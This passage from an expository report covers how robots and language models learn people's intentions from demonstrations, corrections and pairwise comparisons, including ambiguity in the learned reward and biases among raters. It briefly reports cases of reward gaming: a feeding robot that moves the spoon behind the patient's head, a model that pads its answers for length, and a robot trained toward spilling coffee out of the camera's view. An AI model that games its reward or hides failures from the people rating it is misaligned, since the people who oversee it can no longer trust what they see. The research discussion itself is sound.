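People don't always prefer the assistance that makes them fastest. Before the feeding experiment, Javdani and colleagues asked ten people with experience in robotics to pick up objects with a robot arm. The participants were faster with the method that helps towards all goals at once than with blending, and they were aware of this. But they felt less in control with the faster method, and one said of it, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". They also tended to prefer blending, although the difference was not statistically reliable.

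Part of the problem may have been that the robot moved in a way users didn't want, even when it had the right goal. Javdani and colleagues found that people who preferred blending often pushed the joystick against the robot's help. For one user, they calculated what the robot would have done if it had known the goal from the start, and the user's pushes would still sometimes have opposed it.

In the harder feeding task, people preferred the method that gave more help over blending, which gave less. But on average they ranked a fully autonomous robot below steering the arm themselves, even though it was the fastest option. This difference was again not reliable. The autonomous robot chose the bite of food for them, and one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

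More recent work finds the same conflict. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) found that giving the robot more autonomy improved performance but reduced people's sense of being in control. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), Yang, Patel and colleagues asked people to rate four levels of autonomy for household robots. People largely kept their sense of control when they had programmed the robot themselves, even though it acted autonomously. They seem to mind a robot acting alone less when they have decided what it will do.

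The robot can also learn from how each person does a task. SARI, a system by Jonnavittula and colleagues, starts without a list of goals. It records what the user does with the arm and imitates the earlier movement when the user begins something similar. A separate network checks whether the current movement resembles any recording. If it doesn't, the robot leaves control with the user.

In one study, SARI learned to help open a drawer after six repetitions. In another, ten people used it to drop a lemon into a pan, pour from a can and stir. Its share of control was capped at 60% so that users could always override it. Nine of the ten preferred SARI to unassisted control and to an earlier learning system, which often mistook new tasks for familiar ones and slowed people down. All ten were non-disabled, and only one person who regularly uses an assistive arm tried SARI.

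A robot that imitates a user in this way can learn how the user moves as well as what the movement is for. If the person always takes the coffee around the laptop, so will the robot. But SARI records the arm and the user's commands, not the objects on the table. If someone took the laptop away, the robot would still make the detour, and if someone moved the laptop into the detour's path, the robot might carry the coffee over it.

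The recordings also become less informative as the robot improves. Jonnavittula and colleagues expect users who trust the robot to stop touching the joystick, so the recordings would show only the robot's own behaviour. They suggest keeping only the runs in which the user corrected something.

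## Ambiguity: different intentions that produce the same feedback

Suppose a robot records a hundred trips on which someone steers the coffee to the left of the laptop. The person may be protecting the laptop or may just prefer that side of the table. If both intentions lead to the same trips, recording a hundred more won't help the robot decide between them, even if the link has no delay and the person pays full attention.

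### Feedback as a choice

To work out which intentions fit a signal, the robot needs a model of how people produce signals. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice. The choice set, $\mathcal{C}$, contains the options the person could have picked. A grounding function, $\psi$, maps each option to a trajectory, because a reward function $r$ can score a trajectory but not a push or a button press. People pick options with higher rewards more often:

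$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

This is the probability that someone with reward function $r$ picks option $c$. $\beta$ describes how reliably they choose the best option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always choose the best one.

| Signal | Options | Trajectory each option stands for |
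|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | That trajectory |
| Correction | Every push the person could have made | The planned path, bent smoothly by the push |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | That trajectory |
| Stop button | Press it or leave it alone | The arm stays where it is, or finishes its plan |

In a comparison, the sum has only two terms. If a careful delivery scores 3 and a hurried one scores 2, a person with $\beta = 1$ picks the careful one with probability $e^3/(e^3 + e^2) \approx 0.73$, and a person with $\beta = 2$ picks it with probability 0.88. For a demonstration, the sum runs over every trajectory the person could have shown.

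A correction needs a more complex grounding. If $\xi_R$ is the robot's planned path and $\Delta q$ is the push, the new path is roughly $\psi(\Delta q) = \xi_R + A^{-1}\Delta q$, where $A^{-1}$ spreads the change smoothly over the rest of the motion. The robot then compares the reward of this path with the rewards of the paths that other pushes would have produced.

The robot knows for certain which options the person had only when the feedback is a comparison. Suppose the joystick can move the cup across the table but can't lift it, and the robot assumes that lifting is possible. When the person takes a long detour around the laptop, the robot may conclude that they dislike lifting the cup, even though the joystick didn't let them lift it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work in which a wrong assumption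 about the person's options sometimes had catastrophic effects on what the robot learned.

### Changes that feedback cannot detect

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give ambiguity an exact definition. Let $f(r)$ be the data that a person with reward function $r$ would produce if the robot could collect an unlimited amount. If the person's true reward function is $r^*$, the ambiguity is the set

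$$\{\, r : f(r) = f(r^*) \,\}$$

Every reward function in this set fits the data perfectly. A shortage of answers is a different problem, because more answers can fix it.

Adding a constant to the reward of every step can go unnoticed. Suppose the detour scores 8 and the direct route 5, and both take ten steps. Adding 1 per step raises the scores to 18 and 15, so the person still chooses the detour. The choice is guaranteed to stay the same only if both trips take the same number of steps. If the direct route scored 9 and took five steps, the added reward would bring it to 14 against the detour's 18, and the person's preference would reverse.

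Doubling every reward doesn't change what a perfectly reliable person chooses, but it makes a less reliable person choose the better option more often. A person with reliability $\beta = 1$ chooses the better option 95% of the time when the rewards differ by 3 points, and 99.8% of the time when they differ by 6. The robot can detect the doubling only if it already knows $\beta$, because someone with half the rewards and twice the reliability would choose each option with the same probability.

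Potential shaping is harder to spot. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ makes each step count a little less than the one before. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the potential is 5 at a spot to the left of the laptop and 0 everywhere else. Moving the cup to that spot adds $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ to the reward. Moving it away on the next step subtracts 5, which is discounted to 4.5. The trip's total is unchanged, so the person behaves the same way under both reward functions. An engineer who read the shaped rewards step by step might wrongly conclude that the person liked having the cup there.

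### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

Skalse and colleagues work out how much each source of data leaves undetermined. They assume a finite set of states, unlimited data and a robot with the right model of how the person chooses.

| Data | What the data cannot determine |
|---|---|
| Policy of a perfect demonstrator who uses every optimal action | Anything that leaves the same actions optimal |
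| Policy of a demonstrator who errs as in the choice model | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least potential shaping and rescaling |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories, with errors as in the choice model | Potential shaping |
| Comparisons of trajectory fragments, with the same kind of errors | Only rewards for impossible steps |

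For comparisons of whole trajectories, the potential must be the same at every starting state, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach also remain undetermined.

Comparisons with errors reveal more about people's preferences than comparisons without them. Suppose one person scores a fast delivery at 10, a slow one at 9 and a spill at 0, while another scores them at 10, 1 and 0. Both rank the three outcomes in the same order, so error-free comparisons can't distinguish them. If both err with $\beta = 1$, the first picks fast over slow 73% of the time, and the second does so 99.99% of the time. The robot can then infer from the frequency of mistakes how strongly each person prefers fast delivery to slow, but only if people's errors follow the formula.

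The strength of a preference matters when outcomes depend on chance. If the fast, direct route leads to a spill one time in five, its average score is $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ for both people. The first would prefer the slow detour, which they score 9, but the second would accept the risk of a spill, because they score the detour only 1.

Ambiguity is harmless if every reward function in the set leads to the same result in the robot's intended use. If a robot only needs the best policy for the environment where it learned, most of the sources in the table are good enough, because potential shaping never changes which policy is best. Error-free comparisons are the exception, as the example of the two people shows.

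### Rearranging the table

The same ambiguity can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose the laptop is in the middle of the table, and a detour around either side loses 2 points for the extra distance. One candidate reward function subtracts 10 points for passing above the laptop, and another subtracts 10 for passing above the middle of the table. Both give the direct route −10 and each detour −2, so no feedback about trips across this table can distinguish them.

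Now a colleague moves the laptop to the left side:

| Route | Penalty for the laptop | Penalty for the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −12 | −2 |
| Straight | 0 | −10 |
| Right | −2 | −2 |

A robot that learned the penalty for the middle scores the left and right routes equally, so it may carry the coffee over the laptop.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that most learning methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit the feedback and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the behaviour with the smallest worst-case loss across all of them. Here, the left route could leave the person up to 12 points worse off than the best route, the straight route up to 8, and the right route up to 2, so the robot should go right. This is a sensible precaution, but the robot has to keep track of every candidate,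 and sometimes even the safest choice has a large worst-case loss.

A reward learned from demonstrations can become wrong when probabilities change, even if nobody moves the laptop. Suppose a quick turn beside it spills the coffee 10% of the time. A reward of 10 for a clean turn and −40 for a spill averages $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 40 = 5$. A reward of 5 for both outcomes has the same average, so a demonstrator would act identically under either. With a fuller cup that spills half the time, the first reward averages −15 and the second still averages 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that after such a change, the average reward a robot learned from demonstrations may be wrong by any amount for the affected actions. Asking the demonstrator to compare a clean turn with a spill would have distinguished the two rewards.

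### When comparisons narrow the possibilities most

Comparisons also come out ahead in Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, which appeared in July. Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who knows the right answer should choose examples for a learner. The authors assume linear rewards, $r(\xi) = \theta \cdot \phi(\xi)$, a weighted sum of features like the one Losey and colleagues use. If the person prefers $\xi^+$ to $\xi^-$, then

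$$\theta \cdot \big(\phi(\xi^+) - \phi(\xi^-)\big) \ge 0$$

Each such inequality rules out some possible weights. With unlimited data, comparisons leave a smaller set of possible weights than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do.

The proof is short because the other signals are special cases of comparisons. A demonstration implies that the trajectory shown is at least as good as every other trajectory from the same start. Comparisons can establish the same thing, and can also rank two bad trajectories, such as one that crosses the laptop and one that runs along the table's edge. A correction compares two trajectories from the same start, while a comparison can also involve different starts, so comparisons have no advantage over corrections if every trajectory starts from the same place.

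The result therefore depends on the teacher being able to compare any two behaviours. A thousand trajectories form 499,500 pairs, and a rater sees only a few of them, usually chosen by software. In one of Larian and colleagues' simulations, an agent had to avoid lava. When the software chose queries at random, the agent learned more from emergency stops than from comparisons, because two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava.

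The ranking also changes when feedback is limited. With five signals of each kind, demonstrations ruled out the most weights, because each one implies many inequalities. Jeon and colleagues likewise found in simulations that demonstrations were most useful early on and comparisons later.

The result also requires correct answers. The robot can handle random mistakes if it models them and collects enough data, but a camera angle that misleads every rater produces false inequalities. Requiring rewards to be linear is less restrictive than it seems, because one feature can combine several conditions, such as "fast and full". But someone has to include that feature, as the closed cups in Ngui and colleagues' test showed.

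Finally, the proof doesn't cover cases where luck affects the outcome, because a demonstrator may make the best choice and still spill the coffee. In such cases, demonstrations can provide information that even error-free comparisons of the three outcomes can't. For example, someone who takes the slow detour to avoid a 20% chance of a spill shows that they don't score the outcomes at 10, 1 and 0.

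More feedback of any kind may not solve the laptop problem. If the laptop never moves, "above the laptop" and "above the middle" are always true together, and the data determine only the sum of their weights. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this and recommend teaching in several environments. Their algorithm selected an average of 4 to 12 layouts, depending on the task and type of feedback, and the learner then made almost no serious mistakes in layouts it had not seen. However, the teacher was software with access to the true weights, which a person usually can't write down.

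### Separating wants from mistakes

So far, the robot has known how people turn what they want into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when it doesn't. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes:

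$$p(R) = \pi$$

The robot can observe only the person's policy $\pi$. For any reward function, some planner produces that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output $\pi$. Observing the person in more situations doesn't help, since the argument already assumes the robot knows what they would do in every situation.

In one example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game, and her call is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand.

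People usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and reward function. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless. Another is that they get a reward of 1 for whatever they do. These programs need little more than a description of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a realistic explanation also has to specify human biases in detail.

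Armstrong and Mindermann show that reversing both the goal and the planner produces the same behaviour and adds almost no complexity. The choice formula has the same property, because $\exp(\beta r) = \exp((-\beta)(-r))$. A person who tends to choose what they want is indistinguishable from someone who wants the opposite and tends to choose badly. Researchers avoid this by requiring $\beta$ to be positive, but no observation of behaviour can justify that requirement. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) compares such assumptions to labelled examples in machine learning and mentions the rarely stated assumption that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry.

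*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* acknowledges the objection that people can usually tell what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this ability to shared assumptions that people didn't learn from observation alone. The practical question is how many assumptions a robot needs. If it assumes that people are roughly competent, it can rule out the possibility that someone tried to pour coffee on the laptop on a hundred trips and missed every time. But that assumption isn't enough to distinguish small, consistent errors from preferences. If a person always puts the cup 3 cm to the right of the notebook, they may want space for their elbow, or the camera may be slightly off-centre.

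One response is to model the particular errors people make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers people's preferences along with their false beliefs and tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, although several explanations often fit when only a few actions are observed. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred rewards, and better models reduced those errors.

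Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and also that either the person is close to optimal or the robot knows their reward function in some of the tasks. In tests with simulated people, learning the planner gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network that stood in for the planner was so inaccurate that its errors outweighed the method's benefits.

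Using tasks with known goals still seems promising for interfaces. Gopinath and colleagues did something similar when they told sip-and-puff users which action to perform and recorded the users' slips. An engineer could ask the person to place the cup on a marked spot. If the cup lands 3 cm to the right again, the offset probably comes from the interface.

### Does human supervision leave a permanent error?

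In February 2026, Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, argued that a system trained only on human signals keeps a minimum error that more data and larger models can't remove. Let $R_H(f)$ measure how badly a model $f$ fits the human signals, and let $R^*(f)$ measure its true error. If $f_n$ is the model trained on $n$ signals, the theorem is

$$\liminf_{n \to \infty}\; R^*(f_n) - \min_f R^*(f) \;\ge\; \gamma_H > 0$$

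In words, the trained model's true error eventually stays at least about $\gamma_H$ above the lowest error possible.

The theorem's three main assumptions are that all information about the right answer comes from people, that with enough data, training reaches the best possible fit to their signals, and that every model with the best fit has a true error at least $\gamma_H$ above the minimum. The last is almost the conclusion itself, because the other assumptions only ensure that training produces one of those models.

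Human signals can lose information without creating a gap, although Rodriguez Dominguez attributes the gap to this loss. Suppose raters answer yes/no questions and are right 75% of the time, with random errors. A model that always answers correctly disagrees with the raters on 25% of the questions, and any other model disagrees with them more. The correct model therefore fits their answers best, so $\gamma_H = 0$ despite the noise. As with Cao's capacity bound, a limit on what each answer reveals doesn't necessarily limit what many answers reveal together.

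Bias doesn't guarantee a gap either. In a separate theorem about training on human preferences, Rodriguez Dominguez claims that any bias that varies between policies makes the human-approved optimum worse than the true one. Suppose three routes are actually worth 10, 8 and 3, and raters overrate the second by 1 point. They still prefer the first, by 10 to 9, so the theorem is false as stated. If they overrate the second by 3 points, they prefer it by 11 to 10, and the agent loses 2 points of real value.

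A permanent error follows if two situations need different actions but look the same to the agent and produce the same human signals. For example, the agent and its raters may rely on the same camera, which hides depth. Whether this ambiguity occurs depends on the camera and the task.

The experiments on real preference data provide little support for a general limit. Small models trained on human preferences alone chose the preferred answer in 40% to 44% of held-out pairs, and adding scores from a language model raised this to between 44% and 47%. All of these are below the 50% that guessing would achieve, which suggests a problem with the setup. With 8,000 training pairs, all three models did slightly better without the added scores.

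The theorem allows an exception when another signal provides information that people's signals lack. If $Y^*$ is the right answer, $S_H$ the human signal and $S_A$ the additional one, the condition is

$$I(Y^*; S_A \mid S_H) > 0$$

For a coding agent, running the program can provide such a signal, because it can reveal crashes in code that a reviewer approved for looking correct. In an experiment with maths problems, accuracy at picking the correct solution rose from 70% with the human signal alone to 100% with enough weight on an additional signal. The additional signal was whether the solution's final answer matched the answer key, so the experiment doesn't show how much a less direct signal would help. On programming problems, the result of running each program identified the correct one every time. Averaging that result with a model of human stylistic preferences gave only 48% accuracy,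 the same as the preference model alone. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes this to how the scores were rescaled before averaging.

Independent signals help only with the part of an intention they measure. A depth sensor can show that the cup is above the laptop when the raters' camera can't, but not why the person wants the arm to avoid the laptop.

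## Comparisons: what a choice between two behaviours conveys

A person can compare two recordings of a robot arm by watching both and clicking on the better one, without having to steer the arm or explain what they want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the same kind of judgement to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. But people can only judge the two options in front of them, and the learner has to infer the reasons for their choice.

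### Order and strength

The standard model of these choices, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is the choice formula from the previous section with two options and a reliability of 1. If behaviours $A$ and $B$ have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. If people choose $A$ with frequency $p$, the best estimate of the gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

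Suppose $A$ is a slow delivery of the coffee, $B$ is a fast one, and 80 of 100 answers favour $A$. The estimated gap between them is $\ln(80/20) \approx 1.39$. A single answer shows which delivery the person preferred, but not how strongly. Estimating the strength takes many answers, because it depends on how often they go the other way, whether because one person wavers or several people disagree. If 8 of 10 answers favour $A$, the estimate is still 1.39, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 2.9, so people might not care about speed at all.

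When everyone agrees, the formula gives no finite estimate. If people always reject a clip in which the cup drips on the table, and always reject one in which it floods the laptop, their answers don't show that the flood is worse unless they also compare those two clips directly.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that in practice the same person rarely judges the same output twice. The learner therefore has to estimate the strength of a preference from answers about similar pairs and from other people's answers. Asking people how strongly they prefer one option would help, but developers often discard that information. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which raters chose among eight degrees of preference, but training used only which answer they preferred, so a strong preference had the same effect as a slight one.

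### Pairs that leave the reason open

Comparisons can be ambiguous in the same way as the recorded trips to the left of the laptop. If every clip that avoids the laptop also goes left, "avoid the laptop" and "go left" explain people's choices equally well.

Learning a reward from comparisons can fail badly even with plenty of data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) simulated a robot that feeds a patient with a spoon, and trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons generated from a known reward function. The model correctly predicted 97.6% of the choices in new pairs, but a robot trained to maximise the learned reward fed the patient successfully only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward.

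In most of the clips, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model had learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's, when it should have favoured a smaller distance. A signed difference keeps decreasing below zero, so the robot could get a higher reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The test pairs came from the same kind of clips as the training pairs, so testing on them couldn't reveal the mistake. In a second task, scratching an itch on a person's arm, the reward model predicted 93% of choices, but the robot succeeded only 1.3% of the time.

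Better-chosen clips can distinguish between the two explanations. If people also see the arm pass to the right of the laptop and like it as much as the left-hand route, "go left" no longer explains their preferences. *CRED* (2026) describes a method that chooses the environment as well as the pair of trajectories. In the coffee example, that would mean moving the laptop.

The most informative clips to compare are sometimes failures that nobody wants to record. People can't reject a clip of a robot spilling coffee on a laptop unless the spill has happened or been simulated. Robotics datasets contain few failures because collecting them is slow and dangerous, and researchers often filter out the ones that occur. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three reward models for robots against human rankings of real robot videos. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs as people did for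 picking up and placing objects, but 52% to 62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, two robot hands lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl they had been told to avoid, and all three models gave the video high rewards.

Of these three models, one learned from successful demonstrations and artificially altered copies of them, another was a general-purpose model that the researchers asked for scores, and the third learned from labels of how far each task had progressed. None had learned mainly from people's comparisons, so the test shows what happens when a model learns from few real failures, whatever the form of the feedback. Giving the general-purpose model videos of real failures as examples brought its judgements closer to people's.

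Random comparisons also convey little about rare events. Suppose a hand reaches across the table in one delivery out of 200. About 1% of random pairs will include a hand in at least one clip, so 500 comparisons will contain about five such pairs. But to show whether the arm should stop, people need to compare two responses to a hand, and only one random pair in 40,000 will have a hand in both clips. A designer who wants to teach this exception therefore has to stage deliveries in which a hand reaches across.

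### What the judges see, and who they are

People judge what they believe happened, which depends on what the camera shows. Suppose one way of carrying the coffee spills it 10% of the time in full view, and another spills it 30% of the time behind a monitor, where the camera can't see. People score a clean delivery at 10 and a spill at 0, so the first method is worth 9 on average and the second 7. Raters who don't suspect hidden spills will score every clip of the second method at 10, so training will steer the robot towards spilling out of view. Raters who knew how often the hidden spills happened would score those clips at 7, and their choices would favour the first method.

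The learner can also miss features that matter, as did the method that couldn't represent whether a cup was closed. Tien and colleagues found that hiding such features from the learner can make it more likely to rely on the wrong ones.

Comparisons usually come from many people, and most learners fit one reward function to all of them. Suppose an agent carrying coffee through an office can take a quick route over the desks or a detour. Sixty percent of the staff score the quick route at 3 and the detour at 1. The other 40% have laptops on those desks, and score the quick route at −10 and the detour at 1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group picks the quick route 88% of the time and the second almost never does, so together they choose it in 53% of comparisons. The learner therefore scores it 0.11 higher than the detour and sends the coffee over the laptops. If the two groups' scores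 are on the same scale, the quick route averages −2.2, against 1 for the detour.

The same 53% could have come from a single person who barely cares which route the arm takes. Recording who gave each answer would distinguish the two cases, as would a reward model that predicts a range of scores. Sepúlveda Coelho (2026) studied open-ended accounts of what people want in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* and concluded that RLHF lets majority preferences absorb minority ones.

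Raters can also agree for reasons that have little to do with quality. Lambert lists several biases in comparisons of written answers, including preferences for long answers, certain formats, agreement with the user's opinions and a good opening. Length is hard to deal with because people tend to prefer detailed answers, which are longer. A reward model that learns "longer is better" predicts their choices well, and a language model trained on it can earn reward by padding its answers.

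*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* describes a remedy that uses mutual information to train a reward model whose scores convey as much as possible about people's choices and as little as possible about a chosen trait, such as length. In tests, the method reduced biases related to length, format and flattery, and improved the resulting language models on a range of benchmarks. But someone has to name the trait in advance and decide that people don't want it for its own sake. A robot arm's smooth, quick movement might also impress raters, and an engineer would have to decide whether to remove the effect of speed.

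### Outcomes or decisions

The Bradley–Terry model says that people choose the clip with the higher score, but leaves open what they are scoring. Most learners assume that it is the sum of the rewards during the clip, which researchers call the partial return. An alternative is regret, which measures how much worse the agent's decisions were than the best ones available. For a clip with states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$,

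$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

where $V^*(s_t)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from that point on, and $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the most it can expect if it first takes the action $a_t$.

Suppose each second loses 1 point and a delivery earns 50. Two five-second clips start from the same place, 8 seconds from the notebook, so the best possible total is 42. The first clip ends 3 seconds from the notebook and the second ends 12 seconds away. Neither shows a delivery, so both have a partial return of −5, and a learner that assumes people judge by partial return predicts that they will choose at random. The first clip has a regret of 0, because the best total after it is still $-5 + 50 - 3 = 42$. The second has a regret of 9, because the best total after it is $-5 + 50 - 12 = 33$. A learner that assumes people judge by regret predicts that they will choose the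 first clip nearly every time, and most people probably would.

If they do, the learner that assumes partial return has to fit very different answers to two clips with equal rewards. It may do this by assigning value to the positions in the first clip, when the person only wanted the coffee to arrive.

In 2022, Bradley Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's comparisons better than partial return and led to better learned rewards. But Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that no action's result depended on chance in the earlier tests, so judging an agent's decisions gave the same answer as judging what it gained plus the position it ended in. The tests therefore show that people look beyond the rewards in the clip, but they can't show whether people would forgive a good decision that had an unlucky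 result.

If two clips show the arm taking the same risky turn with the coffee and only one ends in a spill, someone who judges decisions should rate the clips equally, while someone who judges results will prefer the one without a spill.

### Changing the question

Lambert calls the design of these interfaces more an art than a science, because researchers have done little work on how small changes affect people's answers. In some of the clearest experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether an interface could bring people's choices closer to the model of human choice that the learner assumes.

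Participants learned the rules of a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid, losing points for each move and earning them for coins and for reaching a goal. They then compared pairs of short paths. Because the researchers had taught everyone the scoring, they could check the reward learned from these choices against the true one. Some groups saw each path's partial return or regret, while others learned to calculate it before they began. A third set of groups differed only in the question they were asked. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" and the others "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

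| What changed | Intended basis for choices | People (changed / control) | Choices moved as intended | Learned reward improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
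| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not reliably | Yes |

The on-screen numbers had a clear effect, but a real interface couldn't display them, because it would need the reward function that the learner is trying to find. The training and the questions are more practical. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training led to better learned rewards, but their results include an exception. People trained to judge by partial return made choices that followed that model closely, yet the learned reward was worse than the control group's. They attribute this to partial return leaving too much about the reward function undetermined. So getting people to choose the way the learner assumes they do isn't enough if their choices then contain less of the information it needs.

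The evidence for improvement is also weaker than the last column suggests. The researchers judged improvement from graphs of how often each learned reward produced near-optimal behaviour. In the new game, the learned reward improved after training on regret even though people's choices hadn't measurably changed, so some of the improvements may be due to chance.

A follow-up added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that good decisions could have bad results. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider a path's rewards and where it ended, but it significantly moved their choices towards regret. A designer can't tell from the wording alone which judgement a question will produce.

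### Ratings, rankings and other kinds of answer

The format of the answer can also change what people seem to want. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who showed in 1971 that people may choose one option over another yet give the other a higher numerical value. In the coffee example, a rater who scores clips one at a time might give most weight to speed, then notice in a side-by-side comparison how far the cup tilts. A learner that combined both kinds of answer would receive opposite rankings from the same person.

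A person's ratings can vary widely even when the items are the same or similar. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two public datasets in which people had scored similar items more than once on a 100-point scale. Scores from the same person differed by at least 15 points for 20% of the similar pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave harmfulness scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor that differed only in wording.

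In the second dataset, the more consistent raters also gave higher harm ratings, by 13 points on average. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the results rather than averaging out. But someone who rates almost everything at 100 will be consistent automatically, so the result doesn't show that the consistent raters were more accurate.

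*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compares six feedback formats, from a single rating to a ranking in which people could also leave gaps to show how much better one option was. The 360 participants used these formats to guide software that summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photos. People decided faster per item when choosing between two options than when rating one. Longer lists took more time per screen. The researchers recommend ranking several options with gaps, which records some of the strength of preference that a simple choice leaves out.

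All six interfaces let people answer "I don't know", but the software that learned from choices and rankings discarded those answers, along with ties, because its model made no use of them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also excluded "can't tell" answers. A tie between a left-hand and a right-hand detour would show that the person doesn't care about the side, so a learner that discards ties loses useful evidence.

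Other recent interfaces are designed to make each judgement cover more or take less effort. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes an interface that arranges many robot trajectories by similarity on a circular chart, so that people can compare whole groups. Another splits long answers into separate claims and highlights how they differ. Comparing groups gives the learner many pairs at once, but people may not have watched every clip in the groups they rank.

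Comparisons aren't necessarily the best format for a learner. Metz and colleagues tested six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description assigned a value to a type of situation, such as "states and actions like these are worth 3". They ran the tests in ten simulated environments, including walking robots, an object-moving task and highway driving. For each environment, software generated five datasets, each based on 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps or 10,000 descriptions.

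The two kinds of description generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did better for a simulated swimmer. When the researchers added random errors, reward models trained on descriptions kept the most agreement with the true reward, while those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more. Averaging the reward models from all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind in one environment but did no better than average in another. Agreement with the true reward was a poor predictor of how well the trained agent performed. For a simulated humanoid, reward models that agreed only weakly with the true reward still led to nearly expert behaviour.

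No people took part in this study, and the simulation favoured descriptions. The software calculated each one by averaging the true rewards of similar states, which a person cannot do. It also left out comparisons between clips of almost equal value, where real raters make most of their mistakes, and it did not simulate errors from a shared bias, such as a preference for speed. The results show that a learner can use many kinds of feedback, but they do not show which kind people give best.

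### Telling people what to look at

An interface can also tell people which aspect to judge, without changing the format. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested this on a task much like the one in this report, with a simulated arm carrying coffee past a laptop and a person. The robot first learns from demonstrations which features the demonstrator handled consistently. If the demonstrator kept clear of the laptop but paid little attention to the distance from the person, the robot keeps its estimate for the laptop and discards its estimate for the person. It then asks about pairs of clips that should reveal the missing weight, and identifies the feature whose weight is uncertain.

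The learner also has to allow for what the person ignores when following this instruction. Merker and colleagues add an attention factor $\beta_l$ for each feature $l$ to the Bradley–Terry formula:

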